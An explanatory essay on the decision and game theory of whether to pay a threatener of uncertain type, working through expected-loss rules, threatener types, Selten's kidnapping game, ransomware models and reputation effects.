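# Whether to pay a threatener whose goals are unknown

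## What a threat is and what its target may not know

A threat is a statement that the person or group making it will harm someone unless that person does, or stops doing, a stated thing. Kidnappers threaten families, criminals who lock up a company's files threaten the company, and governments threaten one another. The target must then either comply, by paying money or changing its conduct, or refuse and risk the harm. Two fields study this problem. Decision theory is about how to choose when the results are uncertain, and game theory is about choices whose results depend on what others choose. The choice would be fairly easy if the target knew what the threatener wanted and could trust its word, but often it can do neither. The message may be a hoax, the sender may be bluffing, or the sender may intend the harm whatever the target does.

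### Threats, warnings and attacks

*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an article on the ethics of threats between states, defines a threat as a speech act in which the speaker tells someone that she will intentionally cause or allow some harm unless that person takes, or refrains from, some action. The speaker makes both a commitment and a demand, while a warning lacks the commitment. In an example the article takes from the philosopher Martin Gunderson, a dancer is warning his partner if he tells her that he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time, but threatening her if he says he will do it on purpose.

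An announcement of harm may also lack a demand, and the question of whether to pay arises only when there is one. George W. Bush made no demand when he declared that Osama bin Laden would be found dead or alive, because he named nothing that bin Laden could do to prevent it. He did make one when he told Saddam Hussein to leave Iraq within 48 hours or face war.

A plain attack also differs from a threat because it leaves the target nothing to decide, as when a mugger knocks a man down and takes his wallet. Maximilian Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* separates physical coercion, which moves or confines a person's body, from volitional coercion, which arranges the person's situation so that he acts to avoid harm.

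The 2018 article adds that the threatener must intend the target to learn of the penalty. Someone who overhears a plan to punish him has not been threatened in this sense, so threats between agents that cannot communicate fit only a looser definition.

### The baseline

Offers are harder to separate from threats because both have the same logical form, in which the speaker will do one thing if and only if the listener does another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example of "your money or your life", which could come from a robber in an alley or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

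Most philosophers distinguish threats from offers using a baseline, which is how the target would fare without the proposal. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the target likes less is worse than that baseline. A robber makes a threat because a passerby who keeps her purse will get hurt, which would not normally happen. A travel agent makes an offer because a customer who declines to pay gets no holiday, but would not have had one anyway.

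This works only when people agree on the baseline. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay shaped the modern debate, described a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and then proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever of these two baselines the recipient prefers, which makes this proposal a threat. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case. That goes too far, because it implies that a utility company coerces customers when it cuts them off for not paying, since they would prefer free electricity.

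Harry Frankfurt proposed instead comparing the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened at all. The university course handout *Coercion* (2026) presents this as the "subtraction baseline". A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than last month, but no worse off than if he had never opened a shop, so he has only made a poorer offer. But the test leaves it unclear how much to subtract. There would be no beating if we subtracted the slave owner entirely, but it would go ahead as usual if we subtracted only this morning's proposal.

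Game theorists run into the same difficulty. Stuart Armstrong, in *extortion and trade negotiations*, defines extortion by ranking outcomes against a "default", the outcome if the extorter makes no threat. His conditions are these:

- Surrender by the victim is the extorter's best outcome.
- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than either letting the matter drop or the default.
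- Carrying out the threat leaves the victim worse off than the default.

The conditions are exact, but the parties can still disagree about what the default is. Armstrong's best example is the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it was that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. So each side could regard the other as making the threat.

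### Alice and Bob

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a small example that has an obvious default and meets all of Armstrong's conditions. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. In the default, she makes no threat and both keep $10,000. If Bob pays and she doesn't press the button, she has $11,000 and he has $9,000. If he refuses and she presses it, she has $9,500 and he has nothing.

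A Bob who has already paid has only $9,000 left to destroy. To keep the arithmetic simple, the harm counts as a fixed $10,000 either way, even if that puts him $1,000 in debt. The quantities that matter are then:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Demand cost: what the target loses by doing what the threatener asks | $1,000 |
| h | Harm: what the target loses if the threatener acts | $10,000 |
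| p | Probability of the harm if the target refuses | Bob must estimate it |
| q | Probability of the harm if the target pays | Bob must estimate it |
| g | What the threatener gains if the target pays | $1,000 |
| k | What the threatener loses by carrying out the threat | $500 |

Here g equals c because the money passes from the target to the threatener. With other demands the two can differ widely. An apology, for example, may hurt the target a lot and benefit the threatener very little.

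One of these quantities alone can be reason enough to ignore a threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes instructions to language models with several examples of threats to ignore. In one, a man threatens to kill an immortal being, so p is zero. In another, a protestor tells a manufacturer he will stop watering his own houseplants unless it drops a product, so h is zero. In a third, a restaurant patron threatens to destroy his meal unless he is paid $10,000, so h is above zero but far smaller than c.

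### What Bob may not know

Readers of Baumann's story know facts that Bob may not. Game theorists call a player's private information its type, and *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) treats uncertainty about the opponent's resolve as what makes deterrence workable. Bob's uncertainty has several parts, and settling one does not settle the others.

- Is there a threatener at all? The message may be a prank, or Alice may have no button, and then there is nothing further to ask about her.
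- What does she want? A real Alice with a working button may care more about ruining Bob than about his $1,000.
- What does she stand to gain and lose? Even if Bob knows that she only wants money, he may not know whether pressing the button costs her $500 or $5,000.
- Will she carry out the threat? Bob may know that it costs her exactly $500 and still not know whether she would spend that once he has refused and she can get nothing for it.
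- Will she spare him if he pays? An Alice who is certain to punish refusal might press the button after payment too.

Writers on threats have disagreed about the second question. The economist Thomas Schelling held that a threatener should visibly prefer not to carry out the penalty, since otherwise the target will expect the harm anyway and see no point in complying. Nozick replied that someone can make a threat while secretly hoping that the target resists. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* reconciles them by reading Schelling's condition as a requirement about appearances, which feigned reluctance meets if the target believes it. This is a sensible definition, but it does not help Bob, because an Alice who wants his money and an Alice who wants a pretext for harming him show the same reluctance.

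There is a simpler reason to doubt that Alice will act. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) observes that the maker of a promise bears a loss when it succeeds, because he must then deliver the reward, whereas the maker of a threat bears a loss when it fails. Alice would spend her $500 only after Bob had refused, when it could no longer change his decision. She therefore has no reason to spend it unless she has a reputation to protect or has arranged matters so that she cannot back out.

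The last question gets too little attention. In Armstrong's diagram, the extorter has a choice only after the victim resists, so no branch shows a victim who gives in and is harmed anyway. Schelling, however, called the assurances that go with a threat a critical part of it, especially when the threatener wants the target to do something rather than refrain from something. A demand that Bob pay $1,000 implies a promise to leave him alone afterwards, and he has to judge that promise separately from the threat.

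### Credence and expected value

Bob can express these doubts as credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Let p be his credence that the harm will occur if he refuses to pay, and q his credence that it will occur if he pays. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) similarly defines credibility as the probability that a player will fulfil a threat or a promise. The credibility of Alice's threat is therefore p, and the credibility of her implied promise is 1 minus q.

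The expected loss of a choice is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If Bob refuses, his expected loss is p × h. If he pays, he loses c for certain and still bears whatever risk remains, so his expected loss is c + q × h. Comparing the two gives a rule for when to pay. The rule relies on Baumann's assumption that money matters to both players in proportion to its amount. For most people, losing everything is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth, so for them h would have to be larger than the dollar figure.

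Suppose Bob thinks the button is real with probability 0.5. If it is real, he thinks Alice would press it with probability 0.6 if he refuses and 0.1 if he pays. The overall probability that she presses a real button is then p = 0.3 if he refuses and q = 0.05 if he pays. His expected loss is $3,000 if he refuses and $1,500 if he pays. The protection he gets from paying is p − q, which is 0.25 here.

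It helps to keep Bob's reasons for distrust separate because they can affect his choice differently. If his credence in the button falls to 0.25, both p and q halve, and the expected loss is $1,500 for refusing and $1,250 for paying, so paying is still cheaper. If his credence stays at 0.5 but he decides that Alice would press the button half the time even after payment, q rises to 0.25 and p keeps its original value. The expected loss is then $3,000 for refusing and $3,500 for paying, so refusing is cheaper.

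### One act or a policy

Those calculations cover only how Bob should respond to a threat that has already arrived. But other people may learn what he did. Baumann thinks the strongest side effect of giving in is that it encourages others to try the same thing, so meeting a $10,000 demand may cost the target much more than $10,000. He gives the example of a group that holds an American journalist hostage and demands $1 million from the US government. He argues that even if the threat is credible and the government values her life at far more than that, paying is not clearly better. He bases this on the circumstances, including who is watching, and not on any principle against ransom.

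Bob could allow for future threats by adding their cost to c. That still leaves out Alice's decision to threaten him, which she may have based on a guess about how he would respond. Nothing he does after reading her message can change that decision. To take her guess into account, he has to evaluate a payment policy, meaning a rule, fixed or predictable in advance, for which threats he pays and how often.

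The two judgements can differ. Suppose ten people own buttons like Alice's, keep their word, and threaten only those they expect to pay. If Bob always pays, he loses $10,000 in all, even though each $1,000 payment saves him from a $10,000 loss. If all ten know that he always refuses, he loses nothing, because nobody threatens him. Now suppose one of the ten is an unresponsive threatener, who threatens Bob whatever his policy is and carries out the threat if he refuses. Refusing then also costs him $10,000, so the two policies tie.

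Decision theorists disagree about whether the second judgement should govern a choice Bob faces now. Under causal decision theory, an agent should weigh only what his act would cause, and according to Baumann, such an agent gives in to a sufficiently credible threat. Under other theories, Bob should also consider the link between his decision and Alice's prediction of it, and refusing may be the right choice. Better prediction does not obviously favour either the threatener or the target. Baumann imagines two agents who can read each other's source code. The target might be known to refuse, so that nobody threatens it, but it is just as plausible that the threatener commits first and the target sees this and pays.

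The baseline matters when Bob chooses a policy, though it did not when he chose a single act. In the single act, once Bob reads Alice's message, the default in which she leaves him alone is no longer available, and his choice depends on c, h, p and q whether her proposal is called extortion or trade. Baumann notes that the payoffs have the same structure in both. For a policy, the default is what Bob gets when nobody approaches him. A reputation for paying extortionists attracts more of them and leaves him worse off than that default, while a reputation for accepting good bargains attracts sellers and leaves him better off. So he has reason to refuse extortionists and deal with sellers, but only where he can tell which is which. In a dispute like the one over Cuba, the two sides will not agree on that.

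## When paying lowers the expected loss

A payment policy consists of single payments, so before choosing one Bob needs to know how a single payment changes his expected loss. To work this out, he can set aside how paying encourages other threateners and compare only his losses from the current threat if he pays and if he doesn't.

### The payment rule

Paying is cheaper for Bob when its expected loss, c + q × h, is less than the p × h he expects to lose by refusing. Taking q × h from both sides leaves a short rule for when to pay:

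c < (p − q) × h

The right-hand side is the amount by which paying reduces the probability of the harm, p − q, multiplied by the harm, h. If c is $1,000 and h is $10,000, Bob should pay only if paying cuts that probability by more than 10 percentage points.

The value of paying depends on how many percentage points it takes off the probability, however much danger remains. If paying lowers the probability from 8 percent to zero, Bob pays $1,000 to save an expected $800. If it lowers the probability from 90 percent to 75 percent, he is still in serious danger, but he comes out $500 ahead on average.

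### Four types of threatener

Bob cannot directly observe p and q, but he can consider what type of person might have sent the message. Only four types matter for this decision, because Alice either would or would not press the button after a refusal, and either would or would not press it after a payment. The last two columns give illustrative probabilities for each type, not estimates of how common such people are.

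| Type | If Bob refuses | If Bob pays | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional threatener | Harm | No harm | 30% | 12% |
| Bluffer | No harm | No harm | 40% | 58% |
| Unconditional harmer | Harm | Harm | 25% | 25% |
| Reverse threatener | No harm | Harm | 5% | 5% |

The types describe what Alice would do, whatever her reasons. Alice is a bluffer if she has no button, or if she has one but would never press it.

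If Bob refuses, a conditional threatener or an unconditional harmer would harm him, so p is the sum of their probabilities. If he pays, an unconditional harmer or a reverse threatener would harm him, so q is the sum of theirs. Unconditional harmers add the same amount to p and q, and bluffers add nothing to either, so p − q equals the probability of a conditional threatener minus the probability of a reverse threatener.

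In mixture A, p is 0.55 and q is 0.30. Paying costs Bob $4,000 in expectation, made up of the $1,000 payment and $3,000 of expected harm, while refusing costs him $5,500. In mixture B, bluffers replace some of the conditional threateners, which lowers p to 0.37. Paying still costs $4,000, but refusing now costs only $3,700. Paying lowers the probability of harm by 25 percentage points in mixture A and 7 in mixture B, and it must lower it by more than 10 points to reduce Bob's expected loss.

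Bob still can't ignore evidence about bluffers, because the four probabilities must add up to one, so a larger share for bluffers means a smaller share for at least one other type. Suppose the extra 18 points for bluffers in mixture A had come from the unconditional harmers, leaving those at 7 percent. Then p would be 0.37, as in mixture B, but q would be only 0.12. Bob would expect to lose $3,700 by refusing and $2,200 by paying. Paying would therefore be worthwhile here but not in mixture B, even though the two threats are equally credible.

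Bob can treat an Alice who acts on a whim as a mixture of types. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.05, as before, the mixture could be 30 percent conditional threateners and 5 percent reverse threateners, or 25 percent conditional threateners and 5 percent unconditional harmers, with bluffers making up the rest. He doesn't need to know which, because paying lowers the chance of harm by 25 percentage points either way.

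### Why anyone would harm a target that has paid

Bluffers and conditional threateners are familiar. The other two types seem stranger because it is hard to see what Alice gains by pressing the button once she has the money. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book about threats against states with nuclear programmes, gives several reasons why a target may suffer even after it complies. The threatener may have other demands backed by the same punishment. There may be more than one threatener, and satisfying one does not stop the rest. Complying may also reveal something that invites further threats.

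South Africa faced several demands in the 1970s and 1980s. Its leaders thought that conceding on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, because other countries were also using sanctions to oppose apartheid. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions without them. Both governments thought that punishment was likely and that compliance would do little to prevent it.

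These are two of the book's four case studies, so they show how a credible threat can fail but are little evidence of how often it fails for this reason. Iran is a partial exception. It scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 although nobody had tried to assure it that it would be safe afterwards. The American invasion of Iraq had made the threat of force credible and severe. The payment rule allows for this, because even a small difference between p and q can justify a concession if h is large enough.

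Reverse threateners are rarer, but a target can create one if complying incriminates it. A government that hands over a secret weapons programme proves that it had one, and a rival that would have accepted a denial may then punish it. Paying can also cause harm where the law punishes people for paying ransoms.

### The tortoise-napper

Alice's type depends on her preferences, and sometimes on just one of them. Bonanno's (2015) game theory textbook includes an exercise about a kidnapper, Mr. T, who has taken a tortoise named Speedy and wants $1,000. The owner would pay $1,000 to get Speedy back, but would rather keep the money if paying wouldn't change whether Speedy is released or killed.

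In one version, Mr. T tells the owner to leave the money in a park at ten o'clock. At ten, Mr. T will be two miles away, deciding whether to free Speedy, and he will go to collect the money afterward. He makes his decision before he can find out whether the money is there, so p and q are equal and the owner should keep his $1,000.

A cleverer Mr. T collects the money first and then decides. Bonanno considers two kinds of criminal who might do this. A professional wants it known that he frees the hostage when people pay him and kills it when they don't. A one-timer will never do this again, so he has no use for a reputation and would rather kill the hostage to get rid of the evidence. They rank the outcomes as follows:

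| Rank | Professional | One-timer |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Owner pays, Speedy lives | Owner pays, Speedy dies |
| Second | Owner pays, Speedy dies | Owner pays, Speedy lives |
| Third | Owner refuses, Speedy dies | Owner refuses, Speedy dies |
| Worst | Owner refuses, Speedy lives | Owner refuses, Speedy lives |

Backward induction solves such a game by working out the last decision first, then finding the earlier player's best choice given that decision. The professional will free Speedy if paid and kill him if refused, so the owner should pay. The one-timer will kill Speedy either way, so, as Bonanno says, the owner should keep his money.

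The two rankings differ only in the order of the top two rows. Both men want the money, and both would carry out the threat against an owner who refused. An owner who considered only whether the threat was credible could not tell them apart, and would pay even the man who was going to kill Speedy anyway.

The owner in Bonanno's example knows whether Mr. T is a professional or a one-timer. If he didn't, Speedy would certainly die after a refusal, and paying would save Speedy only if Mr. T were a professional. An owner who valued Speedy at $4,000 should then pay $1,000 if he put the probability of a professional above one in four.

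The exercise assumes that the professional cares about his reputation. Elsewhere in the book, Bonanno shows why that is a substantial assumption, using the example of a chain store that considers fighting a ruinous price war against one rival to frighten off a second. If everyone knows the payoffs, the second rival knows that the store will give way to her because it will have no later rivals to deter. She therefore enters regardless of what happened to the first rival, so the store has no reason to fight the first one either. Bonanno concludes that the argument from reputation works only if some player is uncertain. An owner who isn't sure what Mr. T wants has the kind of uncertainty that makes a reputation worth having.

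### Selten's kidnapping game

In Bonanno's exercise the ransom is fixed and the owner pays all of it or nothing. The economist Reinhard Selten studied a game in which the kidnapper chooses the ransom and the family can offer less. The game comes from Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, and Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out its moves:

1. The kidnapper decides whether to kidnap someone. If he doesn't, neither side gains or loses anything.
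2. If he does, he demands a ransom, D.
3. The family offers an amount x, which can be anything from zero to D.
4. The kidnapper may kill the hostage because the offer is too low. The probability of this is a × (1 − x/D), where a is a number between 0 and 1.
5. If he has not killed the hostage at this point, he makes a calculated choice between taking x and releasing the hostage, or killing the hostage after all.
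6. The police catch him with probability r. If he had released the hostage, the family gets its money back.

Selten calls the killing at step 4 non-rational because it doesn't benefit the kidnapper. The killing happens with probability a if the family offers nothing, a/2 if they offer half the ransom, and zero if they offer all of it.

Backward induction starts at step 5. A kidnapper who releases the hostage keeps the ransom if he escapes and suffers a penalty if the police catch him. One who kills the hostage gets no ransom, suffers a loss even if he escapes, and faces at least as heavy a penalty if caught. So he releases the hostage, however small the offer. The hostage is in danger only at step 4. A kidnapper who receives no offer is therefore a conditional threatener with probability a and otherwise a bluffer, and the game contains no unconditional harmers or reverse threateners.

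Suppose the family counts the hostage's death as equal to losing $800,000, a is one third, and the police catch the kidnapper one time in five. Paying the full demand D costs them 0.8 × D on average, because they recover the money if he is caught. Offering nothing costs them one third of $800,000 on average, or about $267,000. If those were their only options, they would pay any demand below about $333,000, as the payment rule implies.

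But they can also haggle. If he demands $300,000, full payment costs them $240,000 on average. An offer of $200,000 costs them only about $231,000, even though it leaves a one-in-nine chance that he kills the hostage. Selten's solution divides the possible demands into three ranges, where W is the family's loss if the hostage dies:

- Up to [a/(1 + a)] × W/(1 − r), which is $250,000 here, the family pays in full.
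- Above [a/(1 − a)] × W/(1 − r), which is $500,000 here, they offer nothing.
- In between, they offer part of the ransom, and they offer less as the demand rises. A demand of $400,000 gets an offer of $100,000, and the hostage then has a one-in-four chance of dying.

At step 2 the kidnapper can foresee all this. He gains by raising his demand until it reaches $250,000. Beyond that he gets a smaller offer and is more likely to end up with a dead hostage and no money, so he demands exactly $250,000. The family pays, and he releases the hostage. At step 1 he therefore expects $200,000 in ransom, allowing for the chance of losing it to the police. He goes ahead if that exceeds r times the penalty for a kidnapper who has released his hostage. If r is one fifth, the penalty would have to be equivalent to more than $1 million to deter him.

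So the family pays only because of the risk of a killing, though in equilibrium nobody dies. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, apply the game to criminals who lock up computer files. They point out that if a is zero, the best ransom the criminal can demand is zero, because victims would know he would accept any offer. He is better off if they believe he might do something senseless. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, had already listed ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would harm the threatener. He can appear irrational, bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, or leave the victim unsure what would be rational.

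For the victim to pay and the hostage to be released, the kidnapper must also know W, the value the victim places on the hostage. Cartwright and colleagues consider a ransomware criminal who knows only that some victims value their files highly and others much less. He may do best to demand a ransom that only the high-value victims would pay. The others then offer nothing and lose their files, although he would have accepted a smaller sum from them.

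### When payment may fail

In Selten's model, the family can buy complete safety by paying in full, but real targets often can't. Cartwright and colleagues add a probability that the victim pays and still loses the files because decryption fails. The highest ransom that victims will pay in full falls in proportion to that probability. If one payment in five fails, the kidnapper in the example above can demand $200,000 instead of $250,000. He can still demand more by being more dangerous to people who refuse.

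They also consider a criminal who can take the money and skip the expense of restoring the files. He cheats if this saves him more than the expected extra punishment for destroying the files. Victims foresee this and pay nothing, so he has no reason to attack them. If courts punish him equally whether or not he restores the files, even a tiny saving makes the attacks unprofitable. A criminal who attacks many victims can avoid this problem by building a reputation for keeping his word, which makes him similar to Bonanno's professional.

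### When capture depends on the hostage's fate

Selten also assumed that the police are equally likely to catch a kidnapper whether he releases or kills his hostage. Iqbal and colleagues used a separate probability of capture for each case because the police may put more effort into catching a murderer. They also assumed that a killing hurts the family more if the killer escapes.

The kidnapper still prefers to release the hostage at step 5 if capture is more likely after a killing, but he may prefer to kill if capture is more likely after a release. Release is riskier when the hostage can identify him, and the one-timer killed Speedy to destroy the evidence. But a kidnapper who foresaw at step 1 that he would kill the hostage would not kidnap anyone, because in this game a killing always leaves him with a loss. A preference for killing therefore matters mainly when something changes after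 the abduction, for instance if the hostage sees his face.

The two probabilities also affect the ransom differently. If the kidnapper is more likely to be caught after releasing the hostage, the family is more likely to get its money back, so it is willing to pay more. If that probability rises from one fifth to one half in the example, the ransom rises from $250,000 to $400,000. The kidnapper's expected takings stay at $200,000 because he keeps the larger ransom less often. Better policing therefore deters him only by increasing his risk of punishment.

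Iqbal and colleagues contradict themselves about how the probability of capture after a killing affects the ransom. In one passage they write that a higher probability raises the ransom, but in their discussion they count a lower ransom among its benefits. Their formula supports the discussion. It replaces W with the family's average loss, weighted by the probabilities that the killer escapes and that the police catch him. Suppose the family loses $840,000 if he escapes and $640,000 if he is caught. If the police catch one killer in five, the average is $800,000 and the ransom is $250,000, as before. If they catch three in five, the average falls to $720,000 and the ransom to $225,000.

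Iqbal and colleagues conclude that the police should concentrate on catching kidnappers who kill. Their model supports this only modestly. The whole effect on the ransom arises because the family is less distressed at the prospect of a killing when the killer is likely to face justice. If the family would grieve equally either way, the ransom would not change. Since a is a fixed number, the prospect of a manhunt also cannot restrain the kidnapper at step 4, where one would most hope for it to.

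### Finding out the type

These calculations take the target's uncertainty about the threatener's type as given, but he may be able to reduce it before deciding. The value of further information is the amount by which it lowers his expected loss, which is zero if he would make the same choice whatever he learned.

In mixture A, Bob pays and expects to lose $4,000. If he knew Alice's type for certain, he would pay only a conditional threatener. He would then lose $1,000 in the 30 percent of cases where she is one and $10,000 in the 25 percent where she is an unconditional harmer, an average of $2,800. So he should spend up to $1,200 to find out her type. In mixture B, where he would otherwise refuse, the same knowledge is worth $1,080. Bluffers and unconditional harmers do not affect the comparison between paying and refusing, but recognising one saves Bob a pointless $1,000 payment.

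Bob will rarely learn so much. Any Alice who wants his money has a reason to claim to be a conditional threatener, so he learns little from her claim. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that threateners want to look committed whatever they intend, and that a target should respond only to the strength of the signal. A test helps Bob if some types of Alice are much less likely to pass it than others.

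**Proof of capability.** Suppose that all the bluffers lack a button, everyone else has one, and Bob asks Alice to prove that hers works. In mixture A, asking saves him $1,000 whenever she is a bluffer, so it is worth $400. In mixture B, it is worth $280. Among the senders who pass in mixture B, conditional threateners outnumber reverse threateners by almost 17 percentage points, so he should pay if she proves her threat, although he would have refused otherwise. If the bluffers have working buttons but wouldn't use them, the proof is worthless to him.

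The proof may also do damage. Baumann mentions that a threatener can show commitment by carrying out part of the threat. If Alice can prove her button works only by destroying $1,000 of Bob's money, asking for proof in mixture A costs him an average of $600, more than the $400 the proof is worth. A threatener who shows that she is willing to hurt Bob may also make him doubt that she will stop once he has paid, so a demonstration may raise q as well as p. *When Do Threats Work?* calls this problem the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a state's threat more credible can make its promise of restraint less credible.

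Delaying payment helps if some types of threatener reveal themselves before the deadline and the harm doesn't happen first. Suppose half the bluffers in mixture A would lose interest within a day, and Bob would notice. Waiting a day then saves him $200 on average. But a conditional threatener may treat the delay as a refusal, and Bob would then lose $10,000 instead of $1,000. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance that a conditional threatener reacts this way exceeds about 7 percent, even if waiting causes no other loss.

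Delay is safer if the harm is reversible. In 2014, after police shut down the network that spread the CryptoLocker ransomware, a website built using the criminals' recovered database helped victims recover their files. Victims who had refused to pay could use it if they had kept the locked files. A hostage's family would have no such second chance if the hostage were killed.

**Partial payment.** Proof and delay mostly expose bluffers. A partial payment can show whether the threatener keeps her promises, if both the payment and the harm can be divided. Suppose Alice has locked $10,000 worth of Bob's files in ten equal batches and offers to release each for $100. Suppose also that each type of threatener treats every batch as the table describes. Bob pays for one batch. If he gets it back, Alice is a conditional threatener or a bluffer, and he should keep paying. If he doesn't, she is an unconditional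 harmer or a reverse threatener, and he should stop.

Paying in instalments costs Bob $3,280 on average in mixture A, compared with $4,000 for paying everything at once. It also costs $3,280 on average in mixture B, where refusing altogether costs $3,700, so instalments are worth paying there even though a single payment is not. Most of the saving over a single payment comes from the small chance of a reverse threatener, because Bob would discover the mistake after losing one batch and save the other nine.

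A low offer is different from an instalment. In Selten's game, a family that offers part of the ransom learns nothing before the kidnapper decides whether to kill the hostage, and the low offer itself puts the hostage at risk. Alice's original button raises the same problem because it destroys all of Bob's money at once, and she may take $100 as a refusal.

Instalments also work less well against someone who understands the test. If Alice means to cheat, she can return nine batches to keep the money coming and then withhold the tenth. Bob loses only one batch and $100, but her earlier good behaviour is little evidence of what she will do after the last payment, when she has no future instalments to protect.

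## What the threatener gains and what carrying out the threat costs

Bob's estimates of p and q are guesses about what Alice will do, which depends partly on her own gains and losses. She first decides whether a threat is worth making, before Bob hears from her.

### The threatener's threshold

Suppose Alice has committed herself to press the button if Bob refuses and to leave him alone if he pays. Let r now stand for the probability that he pays. She gains g with probability r and loses k with probability 1 − r, so she comes out ahead on average if r × g is greater than (1 − r) × k. Rearranging gives her threshold:

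r > k/(g + k)

Alice gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so her threshold, the chance of payment at which she breaks even on average, is 500/1,500, or one third. She gains an average of $250 if he pays half the time and loses an average of $125 if he pays a quarter of the time.

Refusals cost Alice money only because she has committed to carrying out the threat. If she could drop the matter for free, any chance of payment would make the threat worthwhile. She might also press the button after only 12 percent of refusals, chosen at random. A refusal would then cost her $60 on average, and the threat would be worthwhile even with a 6 percent chance of payment. Bob would still do better to pay $1,000 than to face a 12 percent chance of losing $10,000, which is an average loss of $1,200.

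Making the threat may also cost something, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* leaves out for simplicity. If Alice must spend $100 to find Bob and deliver her message, her threshold rises to 40 percent. Demanding $2,000 would lower it to 24 percent, but Bob would be less likely to pay that much.

### Baumann's three conditions

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann uses a story about Alice and Bob to compare what the threatener and the target each gain and lose. He expects extortion to work well only if three ratios all favour the threatener.

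| What the ratio compares | Formula | Alice and Bob | Favours the threatener if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain with her possible loss | g/k | 2 | above 1 |
| Demand with what the target saves by giving in | c/(h − c) | 0.11 | below 1 |
| Harm to the target with its cost to the threatener | h/k | 20 | above 1 |

Baumann offers the cut-offs as rules of thumb and does not derive them, but two of them correspond to even odds. When g/k is 1, Alice's threshold is one half. When c/(h − c) is 1, the demand is half the harm, so Bob should pay only if paying lowers the probability of harm by more than 50 percentage points. Nothing changes abruptly at either point. For example, a threatener whose g/k is 0.5 still profits if her targets pay more than two-thirds of the time.

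The condition on h/k is redundant when the demand is for money. In that case g equals c, so if k is less than c and c is less than half of h, then h must be more than twice k. Baumann illustrates the condition with a button that would destroy all of Alice's own money, which lowers h/k to 1. But that button also lowers g/k to 0.1 and raises her threshold to 91 percent, so the threat would fail even without the condition on h/k. The condition matters separately only when the demand is worth more to the threatener than it costs the target. Applying it also requires comparing one person's loss with another's, and no agreed scale exists for that outside money.

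Bob can judge c/(h − c) without knowing what Alice ultimately wants, because he knows what $1,000 and his savings mean to him. The other two ratios depend on k. He may be able to estimate part of k, such as the price of a smear campaign or the prison sentence for extortion, but he can't see how much Alice cares about her reputation. Her gain is easier to guess if she asks for money than if she asks for an apology. Baumann imagines a Bob who has a PhD instead of money and an Alice who can annul it by pressing a button. She can't extort him, because he has nothing she wants.

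Bob can also shift the ratios in his favour without knowing them exactly. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives him his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, g/k falls to 0.4 and h/k to 4.4, and her threshold rises to 71 percent. But his own loss if she carries out the threat rises to $11,000, and he has to convince her that he would spend $1,000 on revenge.

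Bob can also defend himself by hiding what he cares about, so that Alice can't find the most damaging threat. This makes h smaller, which lowers h/k and raises c/(h − c), and Bob wants both changes. Baumann writes that it lowers both ratios, but that is wrong for c/(h − c).

### Why carry out a costly threat

Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing more from him by spending $500 to carry out the threat. She may do it anyway because backing down would cost her more, which is how the forfeits on Ellsberg's list work. Suppose she gives a friend $600, to be returned only if she presses the button. Backing down then costs her $600, compared with $500 for pressing it. Such arrangements are harder to make convincing when the harm would come long after the dispute has ended.

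She may also gain from the harm itself, in which case k is negative. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a target who doesn't know whether this is so. The threatener carries out the threat only if doing so costs her nothing on balance. The target should therefore pay if

c < P(k ≤ 0) × h

where P(k ≤ 0) is the probability that she has no net cost. Bob should pay if he puts that probability above 10 percent. An Alice who would never spend the $500 can therefore profit from his suspicion that she might enjoy it. If he puts the probability at 8 percent, he should refuse, and if his estimate is right he will suffer the harm 8 percent of the time.

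Baumann's model ends when the target pays, so q is zero. That assumption is reasonable if k is negative because Alice wants a reputation, since harming people who have paid would teach others not to pay. It is less reasonable if she simply likes ruining people. Suppose Bob's ruin is worth $700 to her, which makes k −$200. She then gains from the threat whether or not he pays, but she also gains $200 by pressing the button after he has paid, so she is an unconditional harmer and he should not pay.

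### Twenty targets

Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes how a reputation can make carrying out a threat profitable. An extorter has twenty targets and needs them to believe his threats. When one resists, he burns down that person's shop, and the other nineteen pay. Armstrong thinks the extorter might even want one target to resist, because setting one fire and collecting in full from nineteen people may be better for him than getting grudging partial payments from all twenty.

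Suppose Alice has a button for each of twenty people and approaches Bob first. Pressing Bob's button costs her $500, but it may make the other nineteen more likely to pay her $1,000 each. She gains overall if it raises each person's probability of paying by more than about 2.6 percentage points. If it raises each probability by 10 points, she gains $1,900, so her net cost k is −$1,400. If only one target remained after Bob, pressing his button would have to raise that person's probability of paying by more than 50 points.

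As in Bonanno's chain-store example, punishing Bob would not intimidate later targets if everyone knew Alice's payoffs. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a little uncertainty about payoffs restores the value of a reputation in Selten's version of that game. If later targets think there is even a slight chance that Alice likes punishing people who refuse her, she can benefit from punishing early resisters even if she doesn't like it, because later targets may then believe she does.

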